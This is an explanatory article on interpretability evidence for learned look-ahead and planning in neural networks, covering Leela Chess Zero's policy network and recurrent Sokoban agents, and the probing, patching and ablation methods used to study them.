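# Reading future moves and plans from neural network activations as evidence of look-ahead

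## What look-ahead means, and the networks in which it is sought

Look-ahead means choosing a present action using internal representations of later actions or states. A chess player looks ahead when she gives up a knight because she has seen that the recapture lets her rook give mate. Conventional chess programs look ahead by explicitly generating moves, replies and further replies, then scoring the positions at the end of each sequence. Researchers have asked whether a neural network can learn to do something similar in training without being programmed to do it. They have looked for it in the network's activations, the numbers it computes internally while processing an input.

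Good play alone does not show that a network looks ahead, because a strong player may find the same move either by calculating or by recognising a familiar pattern and knowing what usually works there. *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (Jenner, Kapur and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of knight forks, in which one knight attacks two pieces at once. A network could learn that forks tend to be good moves and find them from the geometry of the current board, without representing the capture that comes next. Large networks may work this way too, since earlier work suggests that residual networks, the family that includes transformers, tend to add together the results of many shallow circuits and improve their predictions a little at each layer, roughly as a large collection of rules of thumb would.

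Behaviour that looks more like deliberation is ambiguous in the same way. Certain agents that play the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban solve more levels when experimenters hold them still for a few steps before their first action, as a planner would. In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) start from this observation but treat it as only a partial answer to whether the agents plan, since some other mechanism might produce planning-like behaviour in the environments tested so far. They therefore examine the agents' activations as well.

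### Look-ahead, search and planning

Look-ahead, as used here, needs only one line of play, while search involves generating several lines and comparing them. Suppose a network faces a position in which a knight sacrifice leads to mate. If it represents the sacrifice, the recapture and the mating rook move, and plays the sacrifice because of that representation, it has looked ahead. If it also represents a quiet alternative, rates both and takes the better one, it has searched. Jenner and colleagues claim only look-ahead for their chess network, and they list as a limitation that they did not test whether it compares lines.

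Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024), in *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, similarly distinguish plans from search. They define a plan as a sequence of future actions, and search as a process that generates several plans, evaluates their predicted outcomes and selects the one with the highest value. The plans may be partial, and the evaluation may use rough heuristics instead of an exact simulation of the board, but search must evaluate the alternatives explicitly.

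"Planning" is the loosest of these words. In reinforcement learning, where an agent learns from rewards, it has usually meant consulting a world model, a component that predicts what state follows from a given state and action. A standard example is MuZero, which runs a tree search over a learned model of its environment. Bush and colleagues wanted to study an agent without a world model, so they instead required that the agent form plans, evaluate them by predicting their consequences, and be influenced by them when it acts. They argue that this stays close to older usage. Classical AI treats planning as a search for a sequence of actions that reaches a goal, and a definition from neuroscience describes it as selecting actions by the desirability of their outcomes. Bush and colleagues' definition covers only planning at the moment of decision, not the use of a model during training to improve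 a policy.

The two Sokoban groups can differ on the condition about evaluation. Bush and colleagues accept an agent's avoiding or improving bad plans as evidence that it meets this condition. An agent might do that with a single plan, repairing it wherever it runs into a wall, without ever holding two complete alternative plans at once. Such an agent plans by their definition but does not search by that of Taufeeque and colleagues. Meeting either definition also does not make the process a retargetable search, which would pursue a different objective if only the representation of the objective were replaced.

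### Leela's policy network

The chess experiments use Leela Chess Zero, an engine modeled on AlphaZero, the DeepMind program that learned board games by playing against itself. Leela normally combines a neural network with an external search. The network takes a position as input. Its policy head outputs a probability for each legal move, and its value head outputs the probabilities of a win, a draw and a loss. Monte Carlo tree search then explores continuations from the position. It visits a move more often if the policy head gave it a high probability or if the value head predicts good results from the positions that follow it. The engine plays the move with the most visits.

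Training ties the network to this search, as Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025), in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, explain. If N(a) is the number of visits that the search paid to move a at the starting position, the target probability for that move is its share of all visits:

π(a) = N(a) / Σ_b N(b)

The policy head learns to minimise the cross-entropy −Σ_a π(a) log p(a), where p(a) is the probability it assigns to move a, and the value head learns to predict the final result of the game. Jenner and colleagues chose a version trained on searches that an earlier Leela model had run. Its policy head therefore had to reproduce, in one pass, the result of a search that had examined many continuations. Learned look-ahead would help with that, but so would very good pattern recognition, and the loss is lower for whichever comes closer to the visit counts.

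The interpretability experiments run the network without external search. The position passes through the layers once and the move the policy head rates highest is the answer, so any look-ahead has to happen inside the network. The network is still strong. A slightly smaller policy network from the same family, playing without search as a bot on the online chess site Lichess, reached ratings above 2600 in fast games, which Jenner and colleagues place clearly below the best humans and far above most amateurs.

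Leela's network is a transformer, the architecture of today's language models, with 15 layers and 109 million parameters. It has one token for each of the 64 squares, whereas a language model has one for each fragment of text. At every layer, each square has a vector of 768 numbers, and 24 attention heads carry information between squares. Each head computes a weight for every pair of squares that sets how much one square takes in from the other. Information can flow in either direction between any two squares, unlike in a language model that can draw only on earlier words.

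In the last step, the policy head scores each move using only the final vectors at the square the piece leaves and the square it lands on, called the target square. It turns these into two new vectors, takes their product as the score, rules out illegal moves and converts the remaining scores into probabilities. The immediate move is therefore tied to specific squares at the end of the network. Jenner and colleagues guessed that later moves might also be tied to their own squares, in earlier layers, so they looked there.

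Before studying Leela, the researchers fine-tuned it to work from the current board position alone. The original network takes in the last eight positions, but the experiments used slightly altered positions, for which a plausible history would be hard to invent. The modified network was as strong as the original, and the attention heads that the researchers had already interpreted seemed to serve the same functions.

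### Sokoban and the DRC agent

Sokoban is a single-player puzzle in which an agent moves up, down, left or right on a small grid with walls and has to get every box onto a target square. The boards in these studies have a playable area of eight squares by eight, with four boxes and four targets. When the agent steps into a box, it pushes the box one square ahead if that square is free. It cannot pull a box or push two at once.

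Some mistakes in Sokoban are permanent because the player cannot pull boxes. A box pushed into a corner stays there, since walls block the squares from which the player could push it out. A box pushed onto a target at the mouth of a corridor may seal off another box at the far end. This second mistake is especially hard to avoid for a player who relies on the current state of the board, because the losing push also puts a box on a target. In 1997 Joseph Culberson proved that Sokoban is PSPACE-complete, which places it in a class of problems for which nobody knows an efficient general method. The theorem concerns boards of any size and does not imply that every small level is hard, but it helps explain why researchers adopted the game as a benchmark for planning.

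The agent in these studies is a Deep Repeated ConvLSTM, or DRC, an architecture that Arthur Guez and colleagues introduced in 2019. It is model-free: its designers gave it neither a world model nor a search routine, and it learns from rewards alone. An LSTM is a recurrent network, which carries a memory from one time step to the next. In a ConvLSTM that memory has the form of a grid, and small filters update each cell from the cells around it. The standard DRC stacks three such layers and runs the whole stack three times for every action. Each of these rounds is a tick. If i_t is the encoded board at time t and s the memory of the whole stack, the computation between two actions is

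s_{t,0} = s_{t−1},  s_{t,n} = f(i_t, s_{t,n−1}) for n = 1, 2, 3,  s_t = s_{t,3}

and an output layer then turns the last result into scores for the possible actions. Three layers at three ticks make nine layers of sequential computation per action. The memory survives from one action to the next, so a half-finished plan could in principle persist and grow, whereas Leela begins afresh with every position. It also means that an experimenter can grant the agent thinking steps, extra time steps in which it goes on computing while being kept from acting. Five of them add fifteen ticks.

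In the agent that Bush and colleagues trained, each layer's memory is an eight-by-eight grid, the same shape as the board, with 32 numbers, or channels, in each cell. The design doesn't require a cell's channels to represent the matching square, but local filters make that arrangement natural to learn. This gives researchers a place to start looking for plans in Sokoban, as Leela's tokens do in chess. The filters pass information only between neighbouring cells, so information about one corner of the board would need several applications of the filters to reach the opposite corner. A shortcut called pool-and-inject reduces this problem by feeding a summary of the whole grid back into every cell.

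Two groups trained separate agents with this design. Bush and colleagues are mostly at the University of Cambridge, and Taufeeque and colleagues are at FAR.AI, a research organisation in Berkeley. Adrià Garriga-Alonso is an author in both groups. The networks differ in several respects, which matters where their results disagree.

| | Cambridge agent | FAR.AI agent |
|---|---|---|
| Input | 8×8 grid, each square coded as one of seven types | 10×10 colour image, one pixel per square, outer ring always wall |
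| Training | 250 million steps | 2.003 billion steps |
| Penalty per step | 0.01 | 0.1 |
| Unseen levels solved, standard difficulty | 97.3% | 99.3% |

Both agents trained on the same 900,000 generated levels. They earned one point for each box placed on a target, lost one for pushing it off again, and earned ten for finishing the level.

### Probes, patching and ablation

Research in this field relies mainly on three techniques. One is the probe, a small classifier trained to predict some fact from a network's activations. For example, a probe can predict which way the next box to leave a given square of a Sokoban board will go (up, down, left, right, or never). To get the correct labels, the experimenters let the agent play the level to the end and then note, for every earlier moment, what later happened on that square. The probe receives the vector g of 32 activations at the matching cell,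 computes a score w_k · g for each answer k, where w_k is a list of 32 learned weights, and picks the answer with the highest score. It has 160 parameters in all. Because the labels record what this agent went on to do, a successful probe predicts the agent's own future actions, including its mistakes, rather than just how to solve the level.

Activation patching tests whether a part of the network matters to the output. Jenner and colleagues explain it on a puzzle in which White's only winning move is a knight sacrifice on g6. Black has to take the knight with a pawn, and White's rook then mates on h4. They run the network on this position and on a corrupted version with a small change on h6. Then they run the original position again, but replace the activations at one square and layer with those from the corrupted run. Suppose they choose h4, which White's rook does not reach until White's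 second turn. If the network now loses confidence in the knight move, the activations at h4 must have held information that the first move depended on.

The usual measure of lost confidence is the log odds reduction, the fall in log(p/(1−p)) for the correct move, where p is its probability. A reduction of 1.5 takes a move from 50% to 18%, or from 90% to 67%. The method can detect only information that differs between the two runs, so its results depend on the choice of corrupted position. A drastic change to the board would alter activations nearly everywhere and provide little evidence about look-ahead. Jenner and colleagues therefore looked for small changes that overturn the big network's choice but barely affect a much weaker network.

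Ablation is a cruder method, in which the experimenter sets a component to zero and sees what fails. A single attention head in Leela has 64 × 64 = 4,096 weights, one for each ordered pair of squares. One of them controls how much information moves from h4, the square of the later rook move, to g6, the square of the immediate knight move. Setting that weight to zero blocks that flow and leaves everything else in place. Performance can also drop after an ablation because of general damage, since the network may never encounter a zero at that point in normal operation. Jenner and colleagues therefore compare each targeted ablation with others, such as setting the other 4,095 weights in the same head to zero.

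### What a probe can and cannot establish

Probe results are hard to interpret in these settings because the information needed to decode future actions is always present. Sokoban has no randomness and no opponent, and the trained Cambridge agent always takes the highest-scoring action. The starting board determines the first action, which determines the next board. That board and the agent's memory determine the second action, and so on to the end of the level. Every later action is therefore a function of the starting board, and a decoder powerful enough to contain a copy of the agent and the rules of the game could compute it from the raw board without using any activations.

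The same holds for an agent that does not plan, such as one that walks right until it meets a wall and then turns upwards. The layout of the walls determines its tenth action, so a sufficiently strong decoder would predict that action perfectly, even though nothing inside the agent represents it.

In chess, unlike Sokoban, an opponent also chooses moves. When the opponent's reply isn't forced, the third move depends on it, and neither the board nor Leela's activations could determine that move. Jenner and colleagues therefore kept only puzzles with a forced line. The puzzle collection already guaranteed a single winning move at each of the player's turns, and they discarded any puzzle in which a small network gave the expected reply a probability below 50%. This makes the third move predictable, but it also brings back the difficulty from Sokoban, because the position now determines the whole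 line.

Successful decoding is therefore informative only if the decoder could not have done the computation itself. One safeguard is to keep the probe simple. A classifier with 160 parameters that takes one cell as input is too small to simulate Sokoban, so if it can predict the direction in which a box will leave a square twenty steps later, the network must already have done most of the necessary computation. However, a linear probe detects only what the activations encode linearly, and Bush and colleagues concede that assuming linear encoding may be too restrictive for other agents. When such a probe fails, the information may be absent or may be encoded in another form.

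The other safeguard is a baseline. Bush and colleagues trained identical probes on the raw board, which shows how much of the future a probe of that size can predict from the visible layout. The comparison is slightly uneven for a probe that sees a single square, because the raw board gives it only the contents of that square, while the activations in the same cell already contain information from other squares. Wider probes narrow this gap. When Bush and colleagues let their probes see three squares by three, the raw-board score for upward pushes rose from 0 to 0.40, while the score from the agent's second layer rose only from 0.91 to 0.93. These are F1 scores, which combine the share of predictions that were right with the share of true cases that were found, on a scale from 0 to 1.

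Jenner and colleagues used a different control, a copy of Leela with random weights. This network has learned nothing, but its attention heads still mix information from across the board, and a probe might be able to use that mixture. Probe accuracy was 92% on the trained network and 15% on the random one, so the gap comes from training. A baseline on raw inputs would not have shown this, because it leaves out the mixing that the architecture does.

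Even if a simple probe beats every baseline, the network may not use the information the probe finds. The activations might encode features of the position that make the third move predictable, such as an exposed king on an open file, and the network might choose its first move in some other way. Taufeeque and colleagues raise this concern about their own probes. Following work by Kenneth Li and colleagues on a network trained on the board game Othello, they argue that one has to edit the activations so that the probe's output changes, and then check that the network's behaviour changes to match. They include this requirement in their definition of a "causally represented plan". If z_t is the network's current internal state and s_k is a future state of the board, a simple model m must be able to predict the action a_k that the network takes in s_k, so that a_k ≈ m(z_t, s_k), and the prediction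 must still hold after someone alters z_t.

In practice, one half of that definition can hold without the other. One of their probes predicted which box the agent would push next with an F1 of 0.74, but edits based on it moved the agent's behaviour in the intended direction in only 5.5% of cases. The low success rate alone does not establish whether the agent makes little use of that information in the form the probe reads, or whether the edit was too crude to reach the place where the agent does use it.

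## Leela and the third move of a chess puzzle

In Jenner and colleagues' example puzzle, White's knight gives check on g6, and Black has to capture it because White's queen keeps the king from moving to g8. The capture opens the h-file for White's rook, which moves from d4 to h4 and gives checkmate. If each player's turn counts as one move, the rook move is the third move of the puzzle, and h4 is its target square.

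The square h4 is empty at the start, and the policy head scores the knight move using the activations at other squares. The activations at h4 can therefore affect that score only if some layer moves information from h4 to other squares. The experiments test whether any layer does this, and whether the information concerns the rook move.

### How 900,000 puzzles became 22,500

The puzzles come from Lichess, which uses software to pick positions out of games between people. In each position, one side has an advantage that only one move preserves. Each puzzle comes with its principal variation, the best line of play for both sides. Jenner and colleagues started from 900,000 puzzles whose principal variation has at least three moves. The player to move usually has two turns in that line, sometimes three and rarely more.

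Many such puzzles can be solved by pattern recognition. To remove them, the researchers used a much weaker network called Little Demon 2, which has 390,000 parameters to Leela's 109 million. They discarded a puzzle if the weak network gave more than 10% probability to any of the moves the player has to find. For the example to be kept, the weak network had to give no more than 10% to the knight sacrifice and, on the board after the capture, no more than 10% to the mating rook move. Jenner and colleagues preferred this filter to Lichess's puzzle ratings because it measures what is hard for a neural network, while the ratings are based on how well people do.

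Leela, on the other hand, had to solve the puzzle. The researchers gave it the board at each of the player's turns as a fresh input and kept the puzzle only if it assigned the correct move a probability of at least 50% every time. This was necessary because they were looking for traces of one known line. When Leela gets a puzzle wrong, it may be representing any of many incorrect lines, so the researchers wouldn't know which future squares to examine.

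These two conditions and the one on forced replies left about 22,500 puzzles, or 2.5% of the original set. The requirement that the weak network fail accounts for most of the loss. Jenner and colleagues set the thresholds after looking through a few puzzles, and they report that they did not tune them on any interpretability result. Such tuning might have selected puzzles that showed the effect they were looking for. Sandmann and colleagues later applied the same criteria for the same network and obtained 23,601 puzzles.

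### Choosing the altered boards

Activation patching needs a second, corrupted board for each puzzle. Jenner and colleagues generated candidates by making one change at a time. They added a pawn of either colour to an empty square, removed a pawn, or moved some other piece to an empty square. After they had thrown out illegal positions, a typical puzzle had a few hundred candidates, from which they chose one in four steps:

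1. Leela's probability for the original best move has to fall below 10%. If the move stays good on the altered board, patching has nothing to reveal.
2. The weak network's log odds for that move may fall by at most 0.2. Larger drops often come from obvious changes, such as a new enemy pawn that attacks the square where the piece lands.
3. The altered board must not be much better for the player. The researchers discarded a candidate if Leela's value head raised the probability of winning minus that of losing by more than 0.1, since the old move may then look worse only because the change offers a free queen.
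4. Of the boards that remain, they took the one that changes the weak network's probabilities over all moves the least.

The first two steps separate the networks sharply. Leela's probability for the best move falls from at least 50% to less than 10%. The weak network's probability starts at 10% or lower, and a drop of 0.2 in log odds lowers 10% only to about 8%.

In the example, the altered square is h6, which lies between h4 and the black king on h8, so any piece there blocks the rook's check. The knight sacrifice looks much the same as before, but it no longer leads to mate. If a network evaluated the sacrifice only by its immediate appearance, its answer should change little, and the weak network's answer hardly changes.

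### Patching the third move's target square

Using both boards, Jenner and colleagues patched every square after every layer, one at a time. In the example, patching h6 in an early layer does the most damage to the knight move. The most important square becomes h4 in the middle layers and g6 in the late layers.

The architecture explains the first and last of these results. The two inputs differ only at h6, so in the early layers any difference between the runs must come from that square. The policy head uses g6 to score the knight move, so g6 must matter at the end. However, the architecture gives no special role to h4, which matters only because White's rook will land there two moves later.

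The same pattern holds on average over the whole dataset. Patching the third move's target square in layer 10 lowers the log odds of the correct first move by 1.88, with an error of 0.04 (two standard errors). For a move that starts at 50%, the arithmetic is:

- odds before: 0.5 / 0.5 = 1, so the log odds are 0
- log odds after: 0 − 1.88 = −1.88
- odds after: e^(−1.88) ≈ 0.153
- probability after: 0.153 / (1 + 0.153) ≈ 0.13, or 13%

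A move that starts at 90% would fall to about 58%, and Leela would still play it. The figure measures lost confidence, which may not change the move.

For comparison, the researchers considered the 61 squares other than the altered square and the targets of the first and third moves. In each puzzle they found which of these squares did the most damage when patched, and they averaged those largest effects across puzzles. In layer 10 the average is 0.55, which would lower a move's probability from 50% to 37%. This baseline is demanding because it can use a different square in every puzzle, chosen after the effects are known. The puzzle's solution fixes the third move's target square in advance, yet patching that square has an average effect more than three times as large.

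The researchers chose altered boards on which Leela gives the move a probability below 10%, compared with at least 50% on the original board. Replacing the activations at all 64 squares would make Leela compute its answer for the altered board, so the log odds would fall by at least 2.2 in every puzzle, and by more where Leela initially gave the move a higher probability. The average fall of 1.88 from replacing the activations at a single square is large compared with that minimum.

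However, patching does not show what the activations at h4 encode, only that they differ between the two boards in some way that matters for the knight move. They might represent the rook's arrival on h4, or something less specific, such as whether the line from h4 to the king is open. Jenner and colleagues therefore examined where the information goes and whether they could decode the move itself.

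Leela's value head gives similar results. Jenner and colleagues added this test after the first version of their paper, in the version they presented at NeurIPS, a machine learning conference. They repeated the interventions but measured the log odds of winning instead of the log odds of the correct move. This is not an independent replication, since the value and policy heads share almost all of the network and the researchers had expected them to agree. But it does show that the interventions also affect Leela's estimate of who is winning. The main figures are the same in both versions, but the abstract changed from calling the findings an "existence proof" of learned look-ahead to calling them "clear evidence".

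### Attention from the third move's square to the first

If information at h4 influences the knight move, some part of the network has to carry it to a square that the policy head uses for that move. To find that part, Jenner and colleagues patched the output of one attention head at a time. Of Leela's 360 heads, head 12 in layer 12 (L12H12) had by far the largest average effect.

In 29.8% of the puzzles, the highest of L12H12's 4,096 weights is the one that carries information from the third move's target square to the first move's (from h4 to g6 in the example). A weight picked at random would be the highest in about 0.02% of them.

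In over a tenth of the puzzles, the correct move's log odds fell by more than 1.5 when the researchers set this one weight to zero. Setting the head's other 4,095 weights to zero all at once had a much smaller effect. The effect of the single weight is striking because Leela computes about 1.5 million attention weights for each position (15 layers × 24 heads × 4,096).

The timing also fits the patching results. The third move's target square matters most around layers 10 and 11, and after layer 12 the first move's target square matters more. L12H12 is in the layer where this change happens, and Jenner and colleagues describe it as one mechanism behind it. They say it moves information "backward in time", meaning from the square of a later move to the square of an earlier one, although this all happens within a single pass through the network.

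In most puzzles, however, removing the weight causes a drop of less than 1.5. Other heads may carry the same information, or the correct move may have enough support from other sources. The experiment shows that this connection is crucial in a minority of positions, but it does not show how the information reaches the first move in the rest.

### Heads that follow the movement of the pieces

The mating move matters only because of what the rook does from h4, so Jenner and colleagues looked for parts of Leela that might work out the consequences of the third move. They found attention heads whose attention weights closely follow the legal moves of one type of piece. In a knight head, for example, each square exchanges information mainly with the squares a knight's move away. They identified 22 knight heads, 27 bishop heads and 29 rook heads by inspecting attention patterns in random positions.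 These heads are spread fairly evenly through the layers.

They left out kings, pawns and queens for practical reasons. Few of their puzzles begin with a king move. Pawns move differently when they capture, and separate heads seem to handle the two kinds of move. For the queen, they found at most a handful of heads, and they suspect that Leela mostly combines rook and bishop heads.

To test the piece-movement heads, the researchers blocked information leaving the third move's target square, but only in the heads for the type of piece that makes that move. In a puzzle like the example, where a rook moves from d4 to h4, they would block information leaving h4 in all rook heads, except information going to d4. The network could then still represent the rook's move to h4, but the rook heads could no longer carry information about what a rook on h4 would attack.

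This test used only puzzles whose principal variation is longer than three moves, so that something remained to work out after the third move. The example puzzle would not qualify because it ends in mate on the third move. The typical line has only two moves by the player, so the result covers the less common, longer puzzles.

In 60% of these puzzles, the intervention lowered the log odds of the correct first move by at least 1.5. In control experiments, blocking the heads for other types of piece or making the cut at a random square had little effect. The drop therefore depends on both the future square and the piece that will land on it.

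This intervention is broader than the one on L12H12 because it removes many weights across many layers, so its larger effect is not directly comparable. Jenner and colleagues also point out that piece-movement heads probably serve many simpler purposes. A network needs to represent which squares a rook attacks now, whether or not it looks ahead. A random square is also likely to be less important tactically than h4, so this control does not rule out every explanation based on the current board. Such an explanation would also have to account for the dependence on piece type.

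### The bilinear probe

So far the interventions show that the third move's target square is important. To find out whether the activations identify the third move, Jenner and colleagues trained a probe modeled on L12H12. It receives the target square of the first move, t1, which one can get from Leela's output, and predicts the target square of the third, t3. The probability it gives to square y is

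Pr(t3 = y | t1) = softmax_y( h_yᵀ Uᵀ V h_t1 + c )

Here h_y is the vector of 768 activations at square y after a chosen layer, and h_t1 is the vector at the first move's target square. U and V are learned matrices that each reduce a vector of 768 numbers to 32, and c is a learned bias. To score a square, the probe takes the dot product of the two shorter vectors. The softmax then turns the 64 scores into probabilities.

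In the example, the probe compares the vector at g6 with the vector at each of the 64 squares and succeeds if h4 gets the highest score. The probe is called bilinear because the score is linear in each of the two vectors when the other stays fixed. L12H12 computes part of its attention weights in the same way, from a learned product of the vectors at two squares. The researchers trained new matrices for the probe instead of using the head's own scores as a predictor, because the head did not learn those scores for that purpose.

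They trained a separate probe for each layer on 70% of the puzzles and tested it on the remaining 30%. Accuracy mostly rises through the network and peaks at 92% (±1 percentage point) after layer 12, compared with 15% on the copy of Leela with random weights. Changing the training settings, including the number 32, made almost no difference.

The paper's abstract describes this as predicting the best move two turns ahead with 92% accuracy, but the figure showing that result and the text explaining it concern only the move's target square. To predict the whole move, the researchers trained a second probe of the same form, which takes the third move's target square and predicts the square the piece comes from. It was given the correct target square during training and the first probe's prediction at test time. The paper reports no separate accuracy for the source square or the complete move.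 If both squares must be right for a prediction to count as correct, accuracy on the complete move cannot be higher than 92% and may be lower.

The 92% figure also depends on the choice of puzzles, since each has a forced line that Leela follows correctly. The result shows that Leela's activations contain the continuation when there is one clear continuation.

Erik Jenner, the first author, discussed the probe in *38.3*, an episode of the AI safety podcast AXRP (Filan, 2024). He said he would be worried about claims about the network's mechanism if the probe were the only evidence. The probe is plainly about future moves, but it is only correlational. The interventions are stronger causal evidence, though connecting them with look-ahead takes some interpretation. His argument depends on the probe and the interventions agreeing.

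Jenner told Filan that subtracting the probe's direction from the activations often damages Leela's play, but that random changes can have similarly large effects. The researchers also had no result in which adding a vector derived from the probe made Leela choose a different move. The chess evidence therefore does not meet the test that Taufeeque and colleagues set for a causally represented plan, because it does not show that changing the decoded third move changes the first move accordingly.

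### How far the results extend

Jenner and colleagues do not claim that Leela looks ahead in every position. They chose puzzles where look-ahead should be most useful, and even there the effects vary. Jenner told Filan that a small intervention often lowers a move's probability from 50% or 60% to about 10%, but that some puzzles show no effect. The researchers examined some of these by hand and found plausible reasons in many cases, though he conceded that such explanations need not convince a reader. He guesses that look-ahead always happens to some extent, but that simpler heuristics often determine the move without it, in which case blocking look-ahead would not change the answer. This is a reasonable conjecture, but the experiments do not rule out the possibility that look-ahead is absent in those positions.

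The restriction to puzzles that Leela solves is less serious than it may appear, because Sandmann and colleagues found similar results on 8,648 puzzles in which an intermediate layer favours the correct move but the final output does not. When they repeated all three analyses on these puzzles, the third move's target square again had an unusually large effect, the attention results had the same pattern, and probes could decode the third move. The interventions had somewhat smaller effects, which they attribute to the correct move's lower initial probability. These puzzles still passed the other filters, and the network is the same, so the result does not extend to ordinary positions or to other networks.

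#### First and second moves on the same square

In the example, the knight lands on g6 and the pawn captures it there. The first and second moves also share a target square in 83% of the selected puzzles, compared with 47% of the original collection. These moves are often sacrifices, which are probably especially hard for the weak network, so the filter retains many of them.

This makes the results for g6 ambiguous, because information that reaches g6 could concern the knight's arrival or the pawn's. Jenner and colleagues therefore separated the puzzles in which the two squares differ, about 3,800 of the 22,500. Most of their results show the same pattern in these puzzles but are generally much weaker. Jenner and colleagues suggest that sacrifices may be especially relevant to Leela's look-ahead, or that some of the components they found specialise in sacrifices.

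L12H12 is the exception, because when the first two moves have different target squares, removing the single weight between the third and first moves' targets does less damage than removing the other 4,095. The researchers also tried removing the weight between the third and second moves' targets, in case the head was moving information to the opponent's square instead, and found an even smaller effect. They conclude that the head may do something else in these positions. So the evidence that L12H12 moves information from the third move's target to the first's comes mainly from puzzles where the opponent captures on the first move's target square.

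#### The missing second move

The second move's squares do not stand out in the patching experiment, although a player who calculates the example has to consider that move, the pawn's capture, because it opens the file for the rook. In 83% of the puzzles, the first and second moves share a target square, so patching cannot separate one move's target from the other's. In the remaining puzzles, the second move's target is among the 61 other squares, whose largest effects are much smaller than those of the first move's target.

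Jenner and colleagues say they are unsure why, and offer two possible explanations. One is that the opponent's reply is usually obvious, because they chose puzzles where even the weak network predicts it. The other is that the measure may not suit the opponent's moves. If an intervention suppresses the opponent's best reply, the player's first move does not become worse, so the log odds of that first move need not fall.

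The second explanation works well when the opponent's reply is a defence, since removing a defence can only help the player. It works less well for the example, where the rook can give mate only because the pawn has left the h-file. A network that no longer represented the capture should also miss the mate. The experiments therefore give good evidence about the player's own next move, but little about whether Leela represents the sequence in between. The researchers also have no firm explanation for why the target squares of the first and third moves matter so much more than the source squares.

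#### Newer networks

Jenner and colleagues studied the strongest Leela network officially supported when they began, and Leela's developers have since released stronger ones. Lin, Jin and colleagues (2026) examined one of these, BT4, in *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer*. BT4 also has 15 layers, but it uses vectors of 1,024 numbers and 32 heads in each layer. They approximated its components with a large set of features, only a few of which are active on any one square, and then tried to interpret the features individually.

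Some of these features resemble the piece-movement heads. One carries information from the player's knight to squares the knight can reach, a description that held for every activation in the sample Lin and colleagues checked. A similar feature for the bishop matched its description in 98.7% of cases. In a position where White can mate immediately by moving the queen to h7, they cut the flow from a bishop on d3 to h7 in three such features, and the probability of the mating move fell from 28.8% to 23.4%. The bishop protects the queen on h7, and no later move is involved. This supports the earlier caution that a network can use piece-movement information without looking ahead.

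Lin and colleagues also found that information relevant to a move gathers on its source and target squares in later layers, which fits how the policy head scores moves. They report that one of their example positions shows the same look-ahead that Jenner and colleagues described. This case study is encouraging, but it does not repeat the patching, the ablation of a single attention weight or the bilinear probe across thousands of puzzles, so the statistical evidence still comes from the older network.

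#### A single line of play

All of these experiments follow one line from the start of the puzzle to its solution. They do not show how the network chooses the first move, which Jenner and colleagues list as a limitation. In his conversation with Filan, Jenner described two procedures that would fit the results. The network might first represent a promising mate on h4 and then favour the knight move that prepares it. Or it might represent several possible first moves and rate each by its best continuation. The results could also come from a learned pattern that covers the whole combination at once, without a general procedure for working through moves.

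These possibilities are hard to separate because the chosen puzzles each have only one winning first move and one clear continuation. Jenner mentioned an informal test on a few positions with two ways to start a mating sequence, but his team never developed it into a systematic experiment. *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (2025) studies longer lines and competing first moves in the same fine-tuned network.

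## Leela with longer lines and two good first moves

Diogo Cruz's *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* examines how far ahead Leela looks and whether it follows more than one line at a time. Cruz applied the same techniques and reused Jenner and colleagues' puzzles for lines of three and five moves. Cruz also collected about 2,200 Lichess puzzles with exactly seven moves and another 609 with two plausible first moves.

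### Sorting puzzles by their target squares

Cruz labels each puzzle with a string of digits, one for each move. The digits number the target squares from 1 in the order the moves first reach them, so moves to the same square share a digit. In the knight sacrifice from the previous section, the knight and the pawn both land on g6 and the rook lands on h4, so the label is 112. Three moves to different squares give the label 123. In a 122 puzzle, the opponent moves to a new square and the player captures there.

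A label such as 11223 describes two exchanges in a row. The player moves a piece to square 1 and loses it there, moves another to square 2 and loses it too, and then plays the fifth move to square 3. The labels ignore the squares the pieces come from. To check this choice, Cruz split the 112 puzzles further by source square and found no significant difference in the patching results.

Sorting the puzzles matters because the first two moves share a target square in most of Jenner and colleagues' puzzles, so an average over the whole set mainly describes that kind. When Cruz patched the attention heads separately for each type, L12H12 had its largest effect in 112 puzzles, a log odds reduction of 0.73, which would lower a move's probability from 50% to about 33%. In 111 puzzles, where all three moves land on one square, L11H10 and L11H13 mattered more. No head had a strong effect in 122 or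 123 puzzles. L12H12 therefore matters mainly in one type of puzzle, and the pooled average overstates how generally Leela relies on it to use the third move.

Jenner and colleagues had already separated the puzzles whose first two target squares differ, but that group includes both 122 puzzles, where the second and third moves share a target square, and 123 puzzles, where all three target squares differ. Patching the third move's target square impairs Leela least in 122 puzzles, more in 123 puzzles, and most in 112 puzzles, where the first two moves share a target square.

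### The fifth and seventh moves

The fifth move is the player's third turn, and the seventh is the player's fourth. When Cruz writes that Leela processes information up to seven moves ahead, the count includes the move Leela is about to make.

Cruz trained probes on puzzles of type 1123456 and plotted their accuracy after each layer for the third, fifth and seventh moves. Accuracy is lower for each later move. The paper gives these accuracies only as curves, but Cruz describes the accuracy for the seventh move as considerably low, and only slightly better than that of the same probe on a network with random weights. The claim that Leela looks ahead to the seventh move therefore depends on a small margin. Accuracy also drops sharply at the last layer, probably because the policy head needs only the immediate move.

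Some of the decline may come from the choice of puzzles. Long puzzles are rare, so Cruz relaxed the filters for the seven-move set. The weak network could give the first move a probability of up to 20%, and how it rated the opponent's reply no longer mattered. Leela still had to give each of the first three moves at least 50%, but the stated conditions don't require it to find the fifth and seventh moves. If Leela would play something else at those points, a probe trained on the official solution would fail even if Leela represented its own continuation perfectly.

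The probes show that Leela's activations contain information about the opponent's replies, although patching the square of a second or fourth move that has its own square has no significant direct effect in any puzzle type. In puzzles of type 12345, where every move has its own square, the probes recover both sides' target squares with high accuracy, generally best after layer 13. The opponent's fourth move is harder to predict than the player's fifth. The probe on the random network also does noticeably better on the first two moves than on later ones, so part of the accuracy on the second move does not depend on anything Leela learned.

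Patching the fifth move's target square lowers the log odds of the correct first move in most types of five-move puzzle. The size of the effect depends on how the last three moves are arranged. Cruz describes the arrangements with letters, where different letters stand for different squares:

| Last three moves | What happens | Ending at move 3 | Ending at move 5 | Ending at move 7 | Effect of patching the last square |
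|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAC | The opponent captures the piece that just moved, and the player moves elsewhere | 112 | 11223 | 1123334 | Strong |
| ABC | Each move lands on a different square | 123 | 11234 | 1123345 | Moderate |
| ACC | The player captures the piece that just replied | 122 | 11233 | 1123344 | Weak |

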